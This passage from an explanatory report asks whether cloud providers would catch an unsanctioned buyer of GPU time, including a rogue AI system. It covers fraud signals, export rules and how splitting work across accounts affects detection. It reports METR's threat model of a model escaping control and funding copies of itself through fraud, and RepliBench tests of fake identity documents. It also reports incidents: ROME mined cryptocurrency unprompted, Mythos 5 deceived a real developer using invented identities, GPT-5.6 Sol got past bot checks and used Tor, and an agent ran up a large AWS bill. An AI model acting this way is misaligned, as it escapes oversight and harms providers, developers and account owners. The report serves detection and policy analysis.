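| Sudden change in an account's normal use | An intruder started GPU machines in regions the victim never used | Rarely, since a new account has no normal use |
| Shared details that link accounts | DeepSeek's accounts had payment methods in common | Yes, if the buyer uses several accounts |
| Request for a large GPU quota | Parks asked repeatedly | Yes, above a small size |
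| Use that does not fit the stated purpose | A supposed training company had no students | Yes, if the buyer lies about its purpose |
| Forbidden content | Storm-2139's customers made illegal images | Only if the buyer purchases model output and asks for such content |

Payment removes the signs that are easiest for a provider to notice. An unpaid bill shows up in the provider's books without anyone looking for it, and a victim has a strong reason to complain. To find the remaining signs, the provider has to compare customer accounts, question a customer or examine how the machines are used, and it has less reason to do so when the customer pays on time.

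Training an AI model doesn't suggest theft the way cryptocurrency mining does, which also helps a paying buyer. Mining on rented machines loses money, as Microsoft found, so it suggests that the miner isn't paying for them. A provider can't use a workload classifier to determine whether to refuse a customer who is training a model.

A paying buyer leaves some records that a thief avoids, because most payments pass through a bank or card company that has checked somebody's identity. But these records mainly help investigators who already suspect the buyer. If the buyer got its money by defrauding people, the victims would complain to their banks or the police, and the cloud provider might not hear of it for months.

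A buyer who only wants model output may not need their own account, since a relay service can supply the accounts. The AI company would then have to find the relay before it could look for the buyer.

### Large orders and the people who approve them

The main reason to expect detection is that serious AI work can require a lot of hardware. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour (prices vary by chip and provider), a machine with eight GPUs would cost about $11,500 for 30 days, an ordinary expense for a startup. Renting a thousand GPUs for 30 days would cost $1.4 million, and a 90-day training run on 10,000 GPUs would cost $43 million. At the same hourly price, the average monthly loss would have rented about 300 GPUs in the Parks case and about 760 in the Ho case, both far fewer than the 10,000 in that training run.

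Few providers have 10,000 idle GPUs, so an order of that size would normally involve salespeople, engineers who plan the installation, and lawyers who draw up a contract. The buyer would then have to keep a bank account open and make payments from it for months. At each step, someone could ask about the buyer's owners, finances or plans.

An unsanctioned buyer can deal with a provider's employees and still be approved. Employees at the providers that Parks and Ho defrauded dealt with them for months and raised their limits, even though neither paid reliably. A buyer who paid every invoice would give employees less reason for suspicion and would be a more valuable customer, which might make them reluctant to ask difficult questions.

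Smaller orders get much less scrutiny. Even a buyer who wants a single GPU machine may have to request a higher quota, but that request looks like thousands of others.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, according to BIS, the department's export-control bureau. The rule has apparently not taken effect, since AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, lists it as proposed but not enacted.

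A different US rule gives data centres a reason to ask who owns their largest customers. Until November 2026, export controls did not bar data centres from renting computing power to customers in countries where sending the chips would require a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) said the new rule is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions.

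The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. It covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose parent company has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them.

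The rule should make it harder for a large Chinese company to rent GPUs openly. It does much less to stop a buyer who hides its ownership, because the licence requirement depends on what the sender knows. It also doesn't cover small orders, or an AI system or criminal group with no connection to the listed countries.

### How long accounts would need to last

A buyer might try to avoid scrutiny by splitting its work among many small accounts. Suppose it keeps 100 accounts open and providers close half of them every ten days, with each closure independent of the others and of the account's age. The average account would then last about 14 days, roughly twice as long as PurpleUrchin's accounts at Heroku seem to have lasted.

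About 6.7% of the accounts would close each day, so a buyer keeping 100 open would need about seven replacements a day, or more than 600 over 90 days. Each account would have a one-half chance of surviving any ten-day period, so its chance of surviving all nine periods in 90 days would be 1 in 512, or about 0.2%.

This rate of loss would badly disrupt a long training run. In ordinary large-scale training, the processors constantly exchange results, so losing one account can stop work on all the others. With 100 accounts, one would be closed about every three and a half hours, and the chance of a full day without a closure would be about 1 in 1,000.

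Engineers regularly save a model's progress so they can resume training after a failure. If each closure delayed the run by an hour, the run would lose about seven hours a day. With a four-hour delay, the next closure would usually come before the run had restarted. The accounts would also need very fast connections to each other, which are difficult to arrange across providers. Some training methods need less communication and are less disrupted by lost machines, but they are harder to use.

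Scattered inference, in which each account runs a finished model separately, would lose much less capacity. If the buyer took a day to replace each closed account, about seven of the 100 would be missing at any time, leaving about 93% of capacity. Relays are similar because a customer's next request can go through a different account.

Slow approval of GPU quotas would make both kinds of work harder. If approval took ten days, half of the new accounts would close before they could rent a GPU. To keep 100 usable accounts, the buyer would have to open about 14 a day and have another 100 waiting for approval. A waiting period can therefore help a provider even if its staff never recognise a false application.

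The result depends heavily on how long accounts last:

| Time in which half the accounts close | Replacements per day for 100 accounts | Average time between closures | Chance that one account lasts 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 6.9 | 3.5 hours | 0.2% |
| 30 days | 2.3 | 10 hours | 12.5% |
| 90 days | 0.8 | 31 hours | 50% |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 5 days | 84% |

A single account in the name of a well-documented company could greatly improve a buyer's chances. If half of such accounts lasted at least a year, the buyer would have an 84% chance of finishing a 90-day run without losing the account. A buyer who spread the same run over 100 equally durable accounts would lose one about every five days. One trusted account would therefore be far more useful for training than many ordinary ones, and a provider that wants to prevent unsanctioned training would gain more from examining companies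 that ask for large quotas than from removing small accounts faster.

The single account is also a serious risk for the buyer, because the provider could end the whole run with one decision, and investigators would have a contract, payment records and a registered company to follow. The one-year figure is only an illustration, because nobody has published how long false companies that pay their bills keep their accounts.

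The assumption that closures are independent is too favourable to a buyer with many accounts, because a provider that finds one account can use shared details to find others. Anthropic once banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts this way. But a ten-day half-life may be too short for paying accounts. PurpleUrchin's accounts were free or left with unpaid bills, and some probably closed because they had used up their allowance.

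### Tests and incidents involving AI systems

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described how an AI system might become a buyer in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). In this scenario, a capable model escapes its developer's control, perhaps because someone steals its files or releases them publicly. Copies of the model earn money, spend it on computing power to run more copies, and try to avoid being shut down.

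METR found no decisive barrier to this on a large scale. To show how much money might be available, it estimated that AI agents with 5% of the market for one type of business email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, $200 million would rent about 11,000 GPUs around the clock for a year.

METR recognised that an AI system has no legal identity, but thought it could probably get past basic customer checks by buying through companies. METR based this judgement on reasoning and conversations with experts, and did not test it on real providers. An order for 11,000 GPUs would be far larger than anything in the court records. To buy that many, the AI system would have to either satisfy a provider's staff or spread its purchases over many sellers and hidden accounts.

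The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested some of the skills such a system would need. Its *RepliBench* describes 20 evaluations of four abilities: obtaining a model's files, obtaining money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping them running. In one task, a model had to sign up for an AWS account and pass simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it had to produce a false identity document and a matching photograph for a simple identity check.

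AISI tested seven leading models in 2025. On 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It reached that level on nine of the evaluations in their hardest versions. The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and renting machines of a suitable size, but all of them failed the identity check completely.

Ten attempts is generous for a task like signing up for an account. A model that succeeded only 7% of the time would have a 52% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. At a real provider, the failed attempts could expose the model, particularly if they came from the same device or network. AISI used simulated cloud providers and payment companies where it could, so the test provides little evidence of how a real fraud team would respond.

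AISI expected models to do much better on the identity check soon, because image generators had improved since the test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives newer results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did best on simplified tasks that involved obtaining computing power and money, and had more trouble installing copies and keeping them running.

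Those 11 evaluations may not include the identity check, because they cover model files, computing power, installation and persistence, and AISI describes the check as a barrier to financial services. The rise to 60% is therefore weak evidence that models have learned to pass identity checks. AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions, and it had no evidence that any had tried to do so unprompted. The models it tested are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably score higher.

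An AI system has already taken computing power for a purpose its developer did not intend. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team at Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, a model that can write and run code. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

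The engineers initially treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the alerts came back at irregular times during several training runs. The engineers compared these times with their training records and found that the traffic occurred when the model was running code. ROME had used GPUs for mining and opened a connection to an outside computer. It had not been instructed to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

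ROME faced no buyer checks because the team had already supplied the GPUs. The paper does not give the number of GPUs, the duration of the mining or the amount earned, so it can't show how long detection took. It does show that ordinary security software can detect an AI system's activity without identifying an AI system as the source. The engineers traced the activity to ROME using training records, which a cloud provider would not normally have for a customer's model. If ROME had used the GPUs to run another AI model, the firewall would have had no mining traffic to report.

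In 2026, AISI found models opening accounts with real companies during tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Forkast, AISI ran 122 tests on seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 used several invented online identities to try to get a real software developer to approve malicious code.

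GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts at six companies that provide internet naming and connection services and got past four puzzles meant to stop bots, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's own monitoring detected the test system connecting through Tor, an anonymising network, and AISI stopped the tests still running. Forkast links the use of Tor to Mythos 5's attempt to deceive the developer.

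These sign-ups are stronger evidence than RepliBench's because the companies were real. However, such services are much easier to obtain than GPUs, and some are free. AISI discovered the sign-ups, and the press reports do not mention any of the six companies noticing that their new customer was an AI system. The companies may have had little reason to look, since a handful of accounts would have cost them almost nothing.

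An AI agent can also rent machines through an account that someone has given it. In May 2026, a person asked an agent to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reported that the agent rented five large servers on the person's AWS account and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled the scan. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

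AWS had no fraud to detect in this case, because the agent used a real customer's account with the customer's permission. The account had no spending limit and did not require a person to approve purchases. An agent that exceeded its instructions more deliberately could look the same to AWS, and the account's owner would have the best chance of noticing.

### Would a provider catch such a buyer?

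People who expect providers to catch a rogue AI system argue that buying computing power is the most exposed part of its plan. The system could look for fraud victims anywhere in the world, but comparatively few companies offer large numbers of GPUs, and governments can regulate those companies. Sceptics reply that regulators would have to control even the rental of single eight-GPU machines, which many honest customers use.

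This disagreement depends a lot on the size of the model. If a leading model's files took up five terabytes, one copy would need at least eight machines with 640 gigabytes of GPU memory each. Those 64 GPUs would cost about $92,000 for 30 days at $2 an hour. A provider would probably review a new customer's request for that many GPUs, but plenty of AI startups spend as much. A smaller public model could run on a single machine, and most providers probably wouldn't notice a buyer who paid for just one machine.

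AISI concluded in 2025 that models would face "significant barriers" to using the traditional financial system without human help, while METR did not consider basic identity checks a decisive obstacle. Both views can be right if an AI system can find people to help it. Qian's study of relays describes people who sell the use of their identities, but gives no figures for how often this works. Relying on human helpers is also risky, because they can report the buyer to the police and a provider may recognise an identity that has already appeared on another account.

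Using an account for longer could make detection more or less likely. A 90-day training run gives the provider usage records and several invoices to examine. But a customer who pays those invoices usually gains trust, and Google, for instance, lets accounts in good standing spend more before it charges them. The address reseller FUNNULL appears to have operated for at least 18 months, though it needed much cheaper resources than GPUs.

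An AI system that buys model output instead of renting GPUs could avoid many of these obstacles. If one AI company closed its account, it could switch to another company or to a public model. But AI companies can inspect the requests they receive, so they may notice an agent that is discussing fraud or trying to copy itself. They would have much less evidence if the agent used the model for ordinary work and paid its bills.

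Security monitoring picked up two of the AI systems in these incidents because they did things that security staff already look for: ROME mined cryptocurrency, and Mythos 5 used an anonymising network. In both cases, though, the people who noticed were running the system themselves and could compare the alerts with their own records of what it was doing. A company that rents machines to a stranger doesn't have those records.
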